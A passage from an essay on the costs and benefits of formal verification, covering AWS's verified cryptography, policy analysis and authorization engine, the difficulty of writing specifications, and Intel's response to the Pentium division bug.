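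How much of this gain is due to the proof depends on what AWS would have done without it. If engineers would have released the same code after six months of review, and it stays in use for five years, the proof accounts for about a tenth of the gain. If they would never have risked the change, the proof accounts for all of it. Cook believes the second case applies to the authorization engine. AWS has published no comparison that would show whether he is right, but across a million servers even a tenth of the gain could cover the cost of a proof.

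The need for proof also delayed some of the gain. An automatic optimizer called SLOTHY produced RSA code that was faster still, with improvements of 95–120% for two of the key sizes. When Amazon Science described the work, AWS had not added this code to its library because it was hard to verify. AWS has since fully verified the correctness of SLOTHY-optimized code for a different encryption method, according to SoS-VO's *Formally Verified Post-Quantum Cryptography at Scale*, a summary of a later talk.

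### Security as something customers buy

A cloud provider asks other companies to trust it with their data, so it can earn money from evidence that its systems are secure. Cook argues in the AWS article that the more AWS proves about its cloud, the more it attracts "security-obsessed customers". AWS also uses its proofs in its marketing. In *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, Saidi, an AWS vice president, presents the verified component as part of the system that customers use to protect their most sensitive work.

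The best evidence of demand is for the tools that AWS gives to customers. University College London's *Automated Reasoning for Amazon Cloud Security* reports that in 2017, 7% of S3 customers allowed unrestricted public access to stored data, and that one consequence was a leak of the names and addresses of more than 198 million American voters. Customers had good reason, then, to want a tool that checks their access policies. A developer at Bridgewater, a hedge fund, says the fund uses AWS's policy checker to make sure its policies don't allow data to be taken out. A developer at Goldman Sachs describes getting faster feedback while keeping to strict security standards.

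University College London, where Cook is a professor, prepared this account for a national assessment of its research, so it had good reason to choose enthusiastic customers. Their statements show that banks and funds use the tools, but not that any of them moved to AWS or paid more because of a proof. R in the inequality is probably above zero at AWS, but nobody outside the company can say how large it is.

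Compliance is easier to price, because a buyer who needs a certificate has to pay for it. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying product security, the rule of thumb for the second-highest level is $1,000 per line of code. Klein compares this with under $350 per line for the seL4 kernel proof and concludes that proof can be the cheaper route to high assurance. He admits that the comparison is not entirely fair, since certification covers more than verification. A company saves the $1,000 only if the certifier accepts the proof in place of other work. AWS combines formal verification with certification for some of its cryptography. ICMC's *Fast, Formal, FIPS* (2026), the summary of a conference talk, describes fast, formally verified code that AWS added to a library validated under US federal standards, but gives no figure for any saving on validation.

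### What buyers told Galois

Dodds's article for Galois draws on years of sales calls, most of which ended without a project. He thinks engineers outside the field mostly weigh costs and benefits rationally, and that they turn down formal methods because most proposed projects would cost more than they are worth. He does not think better publicity would change that.

Dodds's first difficulty is timing. A proof yields little until the main theorem is finished, so a client who stops halfway has spent a lot and has almost nothing usable. Clients would ask what they could get for a given sum in a given number of months, and he would realize that the budget would pay for some definitions. When he proposed four times the time and eight times the money, most did not call back. Tests are much easier to sell because even a few find some bugs, and adding more finds more.

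A contractor also can't reliably predict what the whole proof will cost. For AWS-LibCrypto, Galois proved one version of its core theorems for a fixed set of key sizes and another for keys of any size. The two looked almost the same, yet the second took nearly as much work as the first. A few tricky lines of code often account for most of a project's cost, and Dodds finds it hard to tell in advance which ones.

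Buyers also put a low value on the result. Many have "priced in" bugs, meaning they already plan for the cost of failures or design their systems to survive them. One of Dodds's colleagues spoke with a leader at a company that makes high-assurance systems. The company believed that its product was already more reliable than its competitors' and that reliability did not affect its sales. It did care about compliance testing, which it needed in order to sell the product, and its engineers were writing millions of tests by hand. In the inequality, this buyer put L near zero but would have paid for R.

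The last obstacle is that code review, ordinary testing and automatic checks on every change remove many bugs at little cost. Plenty of companies still use these measures too little. L should therefore include only the loss that would remain after them. If they would prevent 90% of a company's expected losses, a proof has to recover its cost from the other 10%. Wayne argues similarly in his essay that going from 99% correct to 100% is much harder than going from 90% to 99%, and that for most of the industry full proof of code is a waste of money.

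Because of these obstacles, Dodds thinks the market is limited to very cautious and well-funded organizations. His view carries weight because he sells these projects and would profit from a more optimistic one. But the high-assurance company in his own example had money and caution and still turned down better correctness, because its sales did not depend on it, whereas AWS's staff believe that theirs do. The companies he describes were also considering made-to-order proofs of code, for which a single client pays the whole of F. Other organizations can avoid that cost by using a proof that someone else has paid for or by choosing a cheaper method.

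### Proofs that many organizations share

A published proof is a public good, meaning that one company's use of it takes nothing away from another's and the publisher cannot easily keep anyone from benefiting. In the invented example, a firm with a hundred servers would gain $1,500 over five years from a proof costing $3 million. If 5,000 such firms run the same code, their combined gain is $7.5 million, more than twice what the proof costs. But no single firm has reason to pay more than $1,500, and each would rather wait for the others to pay, so such proofs tend to need a sponsor.

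The sponsors of seL4 were largely public. Dodds notes that research funding paid for seL4 and for CompCert, a verified C compiler. Andronick says that DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded work to move seL4 into real vehicles, and that grants to small businesses led to some later uses. The seL4 group published the code and the proofs, and by 2019 companies and agencies in car making, aviation, space and defence were using the kernel. Bernardi and colleagues report that CompCert helped Airbus improve the worst-case running time of some software by 12%.

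AWS can also act as a sponsor, because its own gain may cover the cost even if everyone else uses the result for free. Its verified RSA routines are part of s2n-bignum, which AWS (2024) describes as open source. In the same slides, AWS reports that the library nearly doubled the speed of a common elliptic-curve operation on Graviton2, from 6,497 to 12,868 operations per second. More recently, Amazon and outside developers worked under an industry body, the Post-Quantum Cryptography Alliance, to build a verified version of ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on secret keys that should withstand quantum computers. According to the SoS-VO summary, it runs two to nearly three times as fast on Graviton processors as earlier versions.

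Adopting seL4 can be expensive even though its proof is free. A company has to redesign its system around the new kernel, which Andronick calls a decision not taken lightly. It must also stay within the conditions of the proof. The proof Klein describes covers the version for one type of single-core ARM processor. The version for ordinary PC processors had no proof at that stage, so a company that needed it would have got the kernel without the guarantee. For the firm in the example, adoption would be worthwhile only if it cost less than $1,500, perhaps two days of an engineer's time.

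Verifying code that companies already use, as *Verified cryptographic code for everybody* aims to do, avoids most of this cost. The paper reports that, as of 2021, specially written verified libraries matched the speed of the best hand-tuned code but were not widely used. It instead proves the correctness of existing code for two widely used algorithms in AWS's general-purpose library. A company that already uses the library benefits when it next updates. AWS's customers can benefit with even less effort because they rent services that run the verified code. If they pay for the proof at all, they do so through the price of those services.

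Shared proofs therefore weaken the claim that only rich organizations can benefit from formal methods, though someone with money or a public mandate still has to pay for the proofs first. They help most with components that many organizations use, such as encryption, compilers and operating-system kernels. If a small firm has its own billing system, nobody else will pay to prove it correct, because nobody else uses it.

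### Design models and a much smaller F

A firm can lower F for its own software by checking the design instead of the code. In *Formal Methods can't fix everything and that's okay* (2023), an issue of his newsletter Computer Things, Wayne makes much the same cost comparison as the inequality above. He writes that in most software work, bugs do little damage and take little time to fix, so tests and code review are enough. Where bugs cost more than verification, he advises verifying only the part that matters most. He adds that checking a design is often worth the cost where checking code is not.

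His strongest example is the two-engineer team at eSpark Learning, which was rebuilding a large system to handle the load from one valuable customer. According to *The Business Case for Formal Methods*, the bugs the team found in two days of modelling would have lost that customer, so the work saved $200,000 a year in revenue. It also saved $100,000 a year in maintenance. At Ganssle's rate of $200,000 per person-year, two days' work by two engineers costs less than $4,000. If both had also needed three weeks to learn TLA+, as AWS's staff did, the total would have been about $30,000. The inequality therefore holds by a wide margin even though N is one.

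Wayne estimated the savings for his own project, assuming that the team would not have found the bugs in time by testing. But even a tenth of the claimed savings would repay the larger cost within a year. The project needed only a complicated design and a customer whose loss would have hurt, not a large fleet or a rich company.

The engineers got less from their models than a proof of the code would have given them. Wayne says that models are poor at finding simple coding mistakes and bring little benefit when an engineer can keep the whole system in mind. As a rough rule, he would not write a specification for anything that takes less than a week to build.

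## Interfaces that can be specified and stay stable

Comparing the cost of a proof with its gains only makes sense if somebody can write the specification, which is doubtful for many systems. In Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist*, Dodds distinguishes difficult tasks from merely expensive ones. Verifying GCC, a widely used C compiler, would cost a great deal, but researchers know how to do it because they have already verified another C compiler. Money alone might not be enough to verify a web browser, because nobody can state precisely what a browser should do.

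### Five marks of a specifiable system

As a rule of thumb, Dodds writes, the most useful formal specifications often have these characteristics:

- **Mathematically clean:** fairly simple mathematical notions are enough to write it.
- **Easy to reason about:** people or tools can use it to understand the system.
- **Encapsulated:** the system has a clear boundary, and the specification describes what happens there.
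- **Broadly agreed upon:** designers and users accept that the system should match it.
- **Stable under change:** when the system evolves, the specification stays mostly the same.

Compilers, cryptographic libraries, microkernels and parsers (programs that read structured data) fit this description and are also the best-known successes of formal verification. Their fit is weak evidence for the list, because Dodds generalized from such projects. He adds that they fit only because of specification tools that took half a century to develop, so more kinds of system may fit in future.

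Cryptographic routines show what a good fit looks like. SHA-384 is a hash function, which turns a message into a short fingerprint so that a recipient can detect changes. A published standard defines it as a fixed series of operations on 64-bit numbers. One of them is:

S0(x) = (x >>> 28) ⊕ (x >>> 34) ⊕ (x >>> 39)

The symbol >>> rotates the bits of x to the right, so that bits leaving one end return at the other. The symbol ⊕ compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ. The optimized code in AWS-LibCrypto computes the same result differently. It rotates x by 5 places, combines the result with x using ⊕, rotates by 6, combines with x again and rotates by 28. This rotates the three copies of x by 5 + 6 + 28 = 39, 6 + 28 = 34 and 28 places, as the standard requires. According to *Verified cryptographic code for everybody*, a solver confirmed that the two calculations agree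 for every possible x.

The specification of SHA-384 and an encryption method called AES-256-GCM takes 435 lines, and another 168 lines describe how other programs call them. Two computers can use such a method together only if both compute exactly the same function, so everyone has a reason to agree on that function. Slides for the talk *Verified cryptographic code for everybody* also describe this kind of code as highly encapsulated and very slow to change. Much of the groundwork for new cryptography can already exist when a company adopts it. *AWS-LC deploying formally verified PQ crypto at scale* (Kostic, 2026) reports that when AWS added the quantum-resistant method ML-KEM to its library, the developers built on an existing reference implementation.

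Programs call even these routines through an untidy OpenSSL interface, which hides functions behind pointers but has stayed largely backward compatible for years. The Galois team specified it anyway. Dodds (2022) explains in *Formally Verifying Industry Cryptography* that choosing a stable, widely shared interface makes misunderstandings less likely.

### Browsers and PDF files

A browser has no comparable standard for its behaviour as a whole. Dodds suggests that the real specification for such software may be a collection of user stories, short descriptions of what people want to do with it, which are very hard to express formally. Parts of a browser can still have interfaces that can be specified and stay stable. Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues at AWS note in their paper *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* that Firefox contains verified cryptographic code from the EverCrypt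 library.

The PDF format is a better test of Dodds's list because it looks as if it should pass. It has a well-maintained standard, a huge supply of example files and many programs that read them. But when a file doesn't open, the user tends to blame the program that reads it instead of the one that created it. Makers of PDF readers therefore try to repair faulty files, each in a slightly different way, so two programs can interpret the same file differently.

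Galois spent several years writing a formal specification of PDF for DARPA. It worked closely with the PDF Association, which maintains the standard, and created a new language for describing document formats. In a large collection of files, some clearly followed the standard and others were clearly malicious, but the researchers could not classify most files as good or bad. Dodds says he is proud of the work, yet the specification did not match how real PDF readers behave or define how they should.

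PDF was hard to specify because the programs that read it disagree about how to handle files that break the standard. A specification that allowed only files that follow the standard would reject many that people open every day. Anyone writing a looser specification would have to choose among the different ways these programs repair the same file. The PDF Association can change the standard, but it does not control the programs.

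Dodds sees a milder form of this problem with his clients. Some specify a giant system in two slides, and others give him 7,000 pages of requirements. When he tells them the system doesn't match the document, they may say that the difference doesn't matter or that they changed that part six months ago.

His argument is mainly about complete specifications. He writes that most systems do obey some formal specification for their core functions, and a test case is also a limited specification. The Rust language guarantees that a program in its safe subset makes no memory errors, whatever else the program does. Developers can want that guarantee for a browser without fully specifying what the browser should do. Microsoft's rules for Windows drivers and a company's rules for its AI agents are also partial specifications.

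Brooker (2026) also says that a specification need not be complete from the start. When AI agents build the software, he says, developers should refine and extend the specification as they go, and people still have to resolve conflicts between requirements. A specification can be useful long before it is complete, but a proof covers only the behaviour that the specification already describes.

### Access policies as logical formulas

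AWS's customers write their access policies in a language that AWS designed for the purpose. Chakarov and colleagues describe a policy as a list of statements. Each statement allows or denies an action, and it names who may or may not do what to which resource, sometimes under a condition. AWS allows a request only if at least one statement allows it and none denies it:

allowed(r) = (some "allow" statement matches r) ∧ ¬ (some "deny" statement matches r)

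Here r is the request, ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not".

Suppose a photo website has a program that makes thumbnails. Its old policy lets the program read any file whose name starts with "photos/", except those whose names start with "photos/private/". An engineer proposes a new policy that lets it read any file whose name starts with "photos/" and ends with ".jpg". For a file name n, the two policies become:

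Old(n) = starts(n, "photos/") ∧ ¬ starts(n, "photos/private/")

New(n) = starts(n, "photos/") ∧ ends(n, ".jpg")

To find out whether the new policy permits anything that the old one forbids, the engineer has a solver look for a name that makes this formula true:

New(n) ∧ ¬ Old(n)

If New(n) is true, the name starts with "photos/", so Old(n) can be false only if the name also starts with "photos/private/". The solver can return "photos/private/passport.jpg", which satisfies every condition. After the engineer adds the old exception to the new policy, the formula requires a name that both starts and does not start with "photos/private/", so the solver reports that no such name exists. This result covers every possible file name, while a tester could try only some.

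AWS's policy analysis tool, Zelkova, translates access policies into logical formulas and passes them to SMT solvers. Customers use it through services such as IAM Access Analyzer, which warns them when a policy gives outsiders access. By 2019 AWS and its customers were running Zelkova millions of times a day, and 99% of its proofs finished within 160 milliseconds.

The analysis is practical because AWS defines the policy language. A company that runs its own servers might control access with firewalls, file permissions, database passwords and encryption keys, often from different suppliers. To prove that the thumbnail program can reach only the photos, the company would have to model all of these and how they combine. On AWS, one policy language covers access to storage, databases and other services, so one translation into logic works for every customer. AWS also runs the software that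 enforces the policies, so it can decide what an unclear rule means, which the PDF Association cannot do for PDF readers.

The solver cannot determine whether the private photos ought to be private, so the customer still has to choose the right question. Its answers also hold only if the formulas accurately describe what AWS's enforcement software does. If that software handled the asterisk in a file pattern slightly differently from the formulas, Zelkova could prove something false about the real system.

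### Recovering a specification from a working system

AWS's authorization engine enforces the policies. By 2019 it was about ten years old, and more than 200 services now depend on it. AWS's engineers found it increasingly hard to convince themselves that a complex change would not disrupt some customer, so they decided to replace the engine with a verified one that would behave the same way. Because existing verification tools worked poorly on the old Java code, they wrote the new engine in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and translated it into Java.

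Most verified software implements a published standard. In this case, Chakarov and colleagues had to work out the specification from the old code and its documentation. The core of it is short:

1. If a "deny" statement matches the request, the answer is an explicit deny.
2. Otherwise, if an "allow" statement matches, the answer is allow.
3. Otherwise, the answer is an implicit deny.

Details such as how to match patterns like "photo-*.jpg" took more work. The team kept the specification simple enough to read, and made it executable so that they could compare its answers with the old engine's. It did not need to be fast. In the worst case, the specification's pattern matching takes exponential time in the length of the text, while the production code's takes quadratic time. The team proved that the two always give the same answer.

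To validate the specification, the team first compared an early version with the old engine on existing tests and random inputs. A random request almost never matches a random policy, so both would have denied nearly every request. The engineers therefore wrote generators that made matches likely. After about three person-months, the tests were exercising 83% of the instructions and had revealed 13 differences. The team also proved 52 expected properties of the specification, for example that a deny overrides any allow and that two asterisks in a row match the same text as one.

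During 2023 the new engine ran in production as a "shadow". It evaluated real requests alongside the old engine, whose answers still took effect, and the team investigated any disagreement. They started with 0.1% of samples and worked up to 100%. This revealed seven more mismatches, all from errors or gaps in the specification. In one case the team had dropped milliseconds from dates and times, reasoning that policy changes take seconds to spread through AWS. The old engine kept the milliseconds, which sometimes changed the answer.

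The proofs missed these errors because they showed only that the code matched the specification. The eighth version of the new engine agreed with the old one on 10¹⁵ requests. AWS switched to the new engine in early 2024, kept the old one running for another month to compare results, found no differences and turned the old one off.

Switching to the new engine cut the average time per decision by 65% across services. Cook gives a figure of 50%, perhaps because he used a different measure. Part of the gain came simply from rewriting the engine, but the proofs helped the team optimize it further without changing its decisions.

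The finished Dafny program has 2,751 lines of working code and 11,570 lines of specification and proof. Another 1,557 lines describe the Java libraries it uses, and the proofs assume these descriptions are correct. About a third of the effort over four years went into testing and validation, and another third into the translation to Java.

Even with a stable specification, most changes to the code or tools at one point broke at least one proof, sometimes one unrelated to the change. These failures delayed deployment by up to 14 days. The team reduced fragile proof steps from 41 to 4 by giving the solver more explicit guidance, which lengthened the proofs in one module from 300 lines to 1,100.

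### How much traffic an owner needs

AWS's engine handles about a billion requests a second, so it receives 10¹⁵ requests in about 12 days. A firm with a thousand requests a second would need more than 30,000 years to collect as many, but smaller firms can also recover a specification this way because they don't need so large a sample.

If the true share of mismatches is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so an owner who sees no mismatches can be fairly confident that the share is below 3/n. The following calculation assumes that each owner tests all its traffic for a million seconds, or about 12 days.

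| | AWS | Smaller firm |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per second | 1 billion | 1,000 |
| Requests tested without a mismatch | 10¹⁵ | 10⁹ |
| Likely upper limit on the share of mismatches | 3 in 10¹⁵ | 3 in 10⁹ |
| Resulting limit on expected mismatches in the next 12 days | 3 | 3 |

Both owners get the same limit, as long as future requests resemble past ones. Either could miss a fault that appears only on 29 February, for example. AWS needed a huge sample because it must answer a huge number of requests correctly. An owner for whom a single mismatch would be a disaster could lower the limit by testing for longer.

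AWS had two other advantages that may be harder to reproduce. First, its old engine takes policies and a request and returns an answer without changing anything else, so the team could safely run a second engine on the same request and ignore the second answer. A program that charges credit cards could not run twice on live orders unless engineers first disconnected the copy from the payment system. Second, AWS had a single old engine whose behaviour counted as correct. This settled arguments about what the new engine should do, though it also meant the new engine would reproduce any mistakes in the old one. For PDF, Galois instead had many reader programs that interpreted the format differently.

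The staff required may be the biggest obstacle. The paper has 38 authors, all of whom did the work at Amazon, and the team had to write its own compiler to produce Java code that colleagues could read. Chakarov and colleagues believe that nobody had previously used formal verification to replace a heavily used older system with a fast equivalent. Their project shows that a specification can be recovered from such a system, but one success at AWS is little evidence of how often other owners would have the resources to do the same.

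AWS used an approach that takes less work for Cedar, a newer policy language. Its engineers wrote a specification in Lean and proved its key properties, but wrote the production code by hand in Rust. They compare the two on random inputs instead of proving that they agree. This gives less assurance than the authorization engine's proofs, but it does not require proving the production code correct or writing a special compiler. However, Cedar was a new system, so its engineers did not have to work out what someone else had intended.

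### What the cryptography proofs leave out

A theorem about a component guarantees nothing beyond the component's boundary, even if the component is well specified. Dodds (2022) calls the specifications at the boundary the riskiest part of a proof. For example, if a proof assumes that an input is positive and another program passes in a negative number, the proof no longer applies.

The 30 or 40 caveats that Galois attached to its proofs for AWS-LibCrypto describe such boundaries. AWS publishes a list for the library, which it now calls AWS-LC. As of May 2024, the list defined 25 named caveats and also identified 18 functions for which the proofs require special compiler settings. Some examples:

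| Part of the library | What the proof assumes or leaves out |
|---|---|
| All the verified algorithms | Assumes that the functions that reserve and release memory work correctly |
| AES-GCM encryption | Covers only messages whose length is a multiple of 16 bytes |
| Elliptic-curve signatures | Assumes that the first random number drawn produces a valid signature |
| Elliptic-curve key exchange | Leaves out the check that the other party's public key is valid |
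| Some hashing and elliptic-curve code | Assumes that results from different verification tools fit together |

The AES-GCM proof applies to a message of 1,008 bytes but not to one of 1,000, and it covers only certain Intel-type processors. Some other caveats matter less. For example, the main proof for key exchange assumes the result of one test, but a separate proof gives good reason to expect that result. The 2021 proofs do not cover information leaks through running time.

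Flaws do turn up outside such boundaries. In March 2026, AWS announced three flaws in AWS-LC, none of them in an operation on the 2024 list of verified ones (AWS, 2026). Two let an attacker bypass checks on signed data, and the third leaked information through timing. Rogers explains in *Using AISLE to Find Vulnerabilities in Amazon's Crypto Stack* that one of the faulty checks examined only the last signer's certificate when a message had several signers.

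Rogers also reports that HKDF, a method for deriving keys, crashed when a program used it with certain unusual hash functions. AWS had verified parts of HKDF, but only for use with SHA-384. Rogers found these problems with a tool his company sells, so he had an interest in making them look serious, but AWS acknowledged and fixed them. The problems do not contradict the proofs, but they would surprise anyone who had heard only that AWS's cryptographic library was formally verified.

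Caveats can disappear even when experts summarize the work. On the library's front page, AWS reduces the long list to "with caveats". In *Formal Methods at Scale*, Dodds, Launchbury and Magill describe proofs for s2n, AWS's library for encrypted connections, that are rerun after every code change, and conclude that "incorrect code cannot enter production". That holds only for the code and properties that the proofs cover. Dodds warns that a bug in a "verified" system can severely damage trust in formal methods, even if it lies outside the verified part.

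A different kind of proof can remove some caveats. For a widely used pair of elliptic-curve methods, AWS proved in HOL Light that the exact bytes the processor runs give the right result, so the proof requires no assumptions about the compiler. It still relies mainly on the assumptions that the model of the processor is accurate, HOL Light is sound, and the specification is correct. Checking a specification still takes human judgement. On the AWS-LibCrypto project, at least one member of the verification team and one AWS expert reviewed every line.

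## Intel and errors that cannot be patched

AWS corrected the software behind its October 2025 outage in every region within nine days. A chip maker cannot change the transistors in a processor it has already sold, so a serious error may force it to replace the product. This suggests that organizations use formal methods where errors would be most expensive and could not be repaired afterwards. Intel is a good test of this explanation because it made such an error in the early 1990s, and its engineers have since described in detail what they verified and which bugs they missed.

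### How the Pentium divided

In long division, you find one digit of the answer, subtract that many times the divisor, and continue with the remainder. Finding the digit is slow because it takes trial and error. Intel's Pentium processor, released in 1993, used a method called SRT that allows negative digits, so each digit only has to be nearly right. To divide 952 by 34, for example, you could start with 3 tens, which is too many and leaves 952 − 1,020 = −68. The next digit is then −2, which gives 30 − 2 = 28.

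The Pentium worked in base 4 with the digits −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. It produced two bits of the answer per step, while the 486 before it had produced one. Edelman (1997), in *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug*, gives the rule for each step:

p′ = 4(p − qd), where |p′| must not exceed (8/3)d

Here d is the divisor, p the current remainder, q the chosen digit and p′ the next remainder. The limit is 8/3 because even if every remaining digit is 2, they contribute only 2 + 2/4 + 2/16 + … = 8/3. Once the remainder exceeds 8/3 times the divisor, no later digits can make up the difference.

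The chip looked up q in a table of 2,048 cells, using seven bits of the remainder and four bits of the divisor. The designers put 0 in cells that they expected no division to reach. Shirriff (2024), in *Intel's $475 million error*, worked out the table's contents by examining the transistors under a microscope, and found that 16 cells that should have contained 2 contained 0 instead. Eleven of them had no effect, and the other five caused the bug.

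Accounts of the cause differ. Intel said that a script had dropped five entries while transferring the table to the chip. Shirriff thinks that Intel's engineers used the wrong formula for one boundary of the table, because the missing cells fit that mistake exactly. Robert Colwell, the architect of a later Intel processor, wrote that engineers had shrunk the table to save space, relying on a faulty proof, and that the testers had trusted them. Shirriff rejects this story, partly because the chip had unused rows.

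### One wrong division

Deley, in *The Pentium division Flaw*, traces the division of 5,506,153 by 294,911 bit by bit. The chip first scales both numbers to lie between 1 and 2, which makes the quotient 16 times too small, and corrects for this at the end. In decimal, the steps look like this:

| Step | Remainder as a multiple of the divisor | Digit from the table | Quotient so far |
|---|---|---|---|
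| 1 | 1.1669 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.6676 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 3 | −1.3294 | −1 | 1.1875 |
| 4 | −1.3178 | −1 | 1.171875 |
| 5 | −1.2711 | −1 | 1.167969 |
| 6 | −1.0843 | −1 | 1.166992 |
| 7 | −0.3371 | −1 | 1.166748 |
| 8 | 2.6516 | 2 | 1.166870 |
| 9 | 2.6065 | 0 (should be 2) | 1.166870 (should be 1.166901) |

With the correct digit, 2, in step 9, the next remainder would be 4 × (2.6065 − 2) = 2.426 times the divisor, within the limit of 2.667. With 0, it is 4 × 2.6065 = 10.426 times the divisor, and later steps cannot correct the error. The Pentium returned 18.66991 instead of 18.67056, an error of about one part in 29,000.

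Testers were unlikely to find this error by chance, since only about one in 9 billion random divisions goes wrong. Edelman proves that a division can reach a faulty cell only from the cell directly below it, and never before the ninth step. He also quotes the computer scientist Vaughan Pratt's warning that testers who believe a cell is unreachable will not write a test for it.

A logical check could instead cover the whole table, confirming that the digit in every cell a division can reach keeps the next remainder within the limit. Edelman describes an automatic checker by Randal Bryant that does this for tables of this kind. Edelman adds that such a checker must account for which cells are unreachable, or it may reject a correct table.

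### What the error cost Intel

Intel's testers found the bug in May 1994, but the company considered it trivial and quietly corrected new chips. In October Nicely, a mathematics professor, noticed wrong results in his research on prime numbers and told others about them. Tim Coe, an engineer who had designed similar circuits, reconstructed the Pentium's division method from published wrong answers and used it to predict a much larger error. He had no Pentium, so he drove to a computer shop to test his prediction, according to *A Tale of Two Numbers* in Cleve's Corner. The correct value of 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 is 1.33382044, but a Pentium gave 1.33373906. In *details of FDIV bug in Pentium*, Coe (1994) reported that doing this division in the Windows calculator and multiplying the result by 3,145,727 gave 4,195,579, which is 256 too low.

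At first Intel replaced chips only for customers who could convince it that they needed the accuracy. After weeks of bad publicity, and after IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers, Intel offered everyone a replacement, which cost it $475 million.

Very little of that loss came from wrong answers. Shirriff writes that apparently only Nicely noticed the bug in actual use, and thinks society gained little from replacing the chips. But customers could reproduce the error themselves, which made it hard for Intel to reassure them. Intel listed 21 known Pentium errors in 1995, and this one led to the $475 million loss.

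Some programs worked around the flaw by detecting the faulty divisions and recalculating them another way. The Pentium's microcode, the low-level instructions inside the processor, was fixed in the chip, but from 1995 Intel built processors that could load small microcode patches. On the first such model, the patches could hold up to 60 microinstructions. Since then, some errors in Intel chips have been expensive to repair and others fairly cheap.

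### Symbolic trajectory evaluation

*Formally Verifying Processor Security* (McLellan, 2019), a post on the site of a company that sells verification tools, summarizes the reaction of Intel's management to the Pentium division bug as "don't ever let this happen again". In 1996 Intel began proving properties of the Pentium's arithmetic unit. Its main technique became symbolic trajectory evaluation, a form of circuit simulation that covers many inputs in one run. *Formal Verification by Symbolic Evaluation of Partially-Ordered Trajectories* (Seger and Bryant, 1993) had described it before the bug became public. The recall gave Intel a reason to pay for a technique that researchers were already developing.

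Harrison (2003) explains the idea in *Formal Verification Methods* with a seven-input AND gate, which outputs 1 only if every input is 1. Ordinary simulation takes 2⁷ = 128 runs to cover every combination. An engineer can reduce this number by using a third value, X, for "unknown". If one input is 0, the output is 0 whatever the others are, so seven runs that each set a different input to 0 and the rest to X, plus one run with all inputs set to 1, cover all 128 combinations.

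The engineer can also feed in variables instead of numbers, so that the simulator computes a formula for the output. With a separate variable for each input, one run is enough, but the formula contains seven variables. Symbolic trajectory evaluation combines the two ideas. Three variables p, q and r have eight possible settings, one for each of the eight runs above. The first input, for example, is 0 if p, q and r are all 0, 1 if they are all 1, and X otherwise. The engineer then writes an assertion about the output:

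inputs set according to p, q and r ⇒ output equals p ∧ q ∧ r

The left side contains the assumptions about the circuit, and the right side contains the conditions that must follow within a fixed number of time steps. The simulator computes the output once, as a formula in p, q and r, and compares it with the required formula. If the two formulas match, the gate is correct for all 128 inputs.

Using X cannot hide an error, but it can make a correct circuit fail a check. For example, if a circuit feeds a signal and its opposite into an AND gate, the output is always 0, but when the signal is X, the simulator can only report X. The engineer then has to supply more detail. When a check succeeds, the result holds for every behaviour of the circuit model that fits the assumptions. It does not cover later time steps or physical faults that the model leaves out.

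The saving is enormous for real processors, because an instruction that combines two 80-bit numbers has 2¹⁶⁰, or about 10⁴⁸, possible pairs of inputs. For some operations, such as multiplication, the formulas become too large to handle, so Intel's engineers divide multiplication and division into stages and verify each stage separately.

### Proofs about rounding

These checks still require a definition of the right answer. For arithmetic, engineers can use IEEE 754, a 1985 standard that grew out of an earlier Intel chip. It requires the result of a basic operation to be accurate to the last bit. With three decimal digits, for example, 2 ÷ 3 should give 0.667, not 0.666.

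Some algorithms are easier to prove correct with ordinary mathematics than by simulating circuits. Software for Intel's Itanium processors, for example, computed quotients by repeated approximation. A common way to find 1/b is to start with a guess y and repeatedly replace it with y(2 − by). Each step squares the relative error, because a guess of (1 − e)/b becomes (1 − e²)/b. For b = 3, a guess of 0.3 becomes 0.33 and then 0.3333, so the relative error falls from 10% to 1% and then to 0.01%.

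This algebra ignores the rounding that a processor does after each operation. A full proof has to bound all the rounding errors and show that the final result is correct for every input. That takes many small, tedious arguments in which a person can easily make a mistake. Harrison, who worked at Intel before joining AWS, used his proof assistant HOL Light to check such proofs for Intel's division and square-root algorithms.

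### Replacing tests in the Core i7

For years Intel mostly added formal verification to a full programme of testing. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, 2009) describes a project that used it in place of coverage-driven testing, in which testers list all the interesting situations they can think of and generate random inputs until they have hit them. The project covered the execution cluster, the part of the Core i7 processor that carries out calculations. The cluster implements more than 2,700 internal instructions. The engineers still used ordinary simulation for early checks and some stress testing.

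Simulation has a severe disadvantage for chips because it is so slow. A simulation of the whole Core i7 ran at two or three cycles a second, while the finished chip ran at 2.66 billion. Before manufacture, a large server farm simulated about as many cycles in total as one real processor runs in a few minutes.

The verification took about twenty person-years, with five to eight people working at any time. At $200,000 per person-year, the rate Ganssle used for seL4, that is about $4 million, less than 1% of what the division bug cost. By the break-even inequality, the project would have been worthwhile if it lowered the chance of another such loss by one percentage point. The extra cost was probably much smaller than $4 million, because a team doing ordinary testing would have been about the same size or slightly smaller.

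Kaivola and colleagues list five bugs that their verification missed. Three reached the first manufactured chips, and Intel fixed them before the design was ready for sale. Tests of the whole chip caught the other two before manufacture.

| Bug | Where it came to light | Why verification missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong signal when storing negative infinity | Manufactured chip | The specification left this case open |
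| A setting for one thread overwrote another thread's | Manufactured chip | The team had not yet verified this part |
| Wrong type of error report for some memory accesses | Manufactured chip | The agreed protocol with another part of the chip was itself wrong |
| A flag wrongly reported an inexact result | Whole-chip tests | Design and specification both copied an outdated rule |
| Reading a constant corrupted a later comparison | Whole-chip tests | The team had not yet verified this part |

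Three of the five were errors in the specification, the same kind of error that AWS later found when it compared its new authorization engine with the old one. Intel's engineers needed the rest of the chip to discover what they had specified wrongly, just as AWS's engineers needed the old engine. Intel's team also turned its assumptions into automatic checks, which ran during simulations of the whole chip and exposed many assumptions that needed correcting.

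The execution cluster had fewer bugs in the first manufactured chips than any other part of the processor. This is encouraging, but the other parts did different work, and some may be harder to get right. Intel's own engineers wrote the study, and nobody built the same cluster with ordinary testing alone for comparison.

Kaivola and colleagues also explain why Intel had used formal verification selectively. When engineers add it to thorough testing, the tests find most bugs first, so verification appears to achieve little for its cost. Projects had routinely paid for it only where a missed bug would be very visible and expensive. This supports the idea that companies use formal verification because some errors would be expensive and irreversible.

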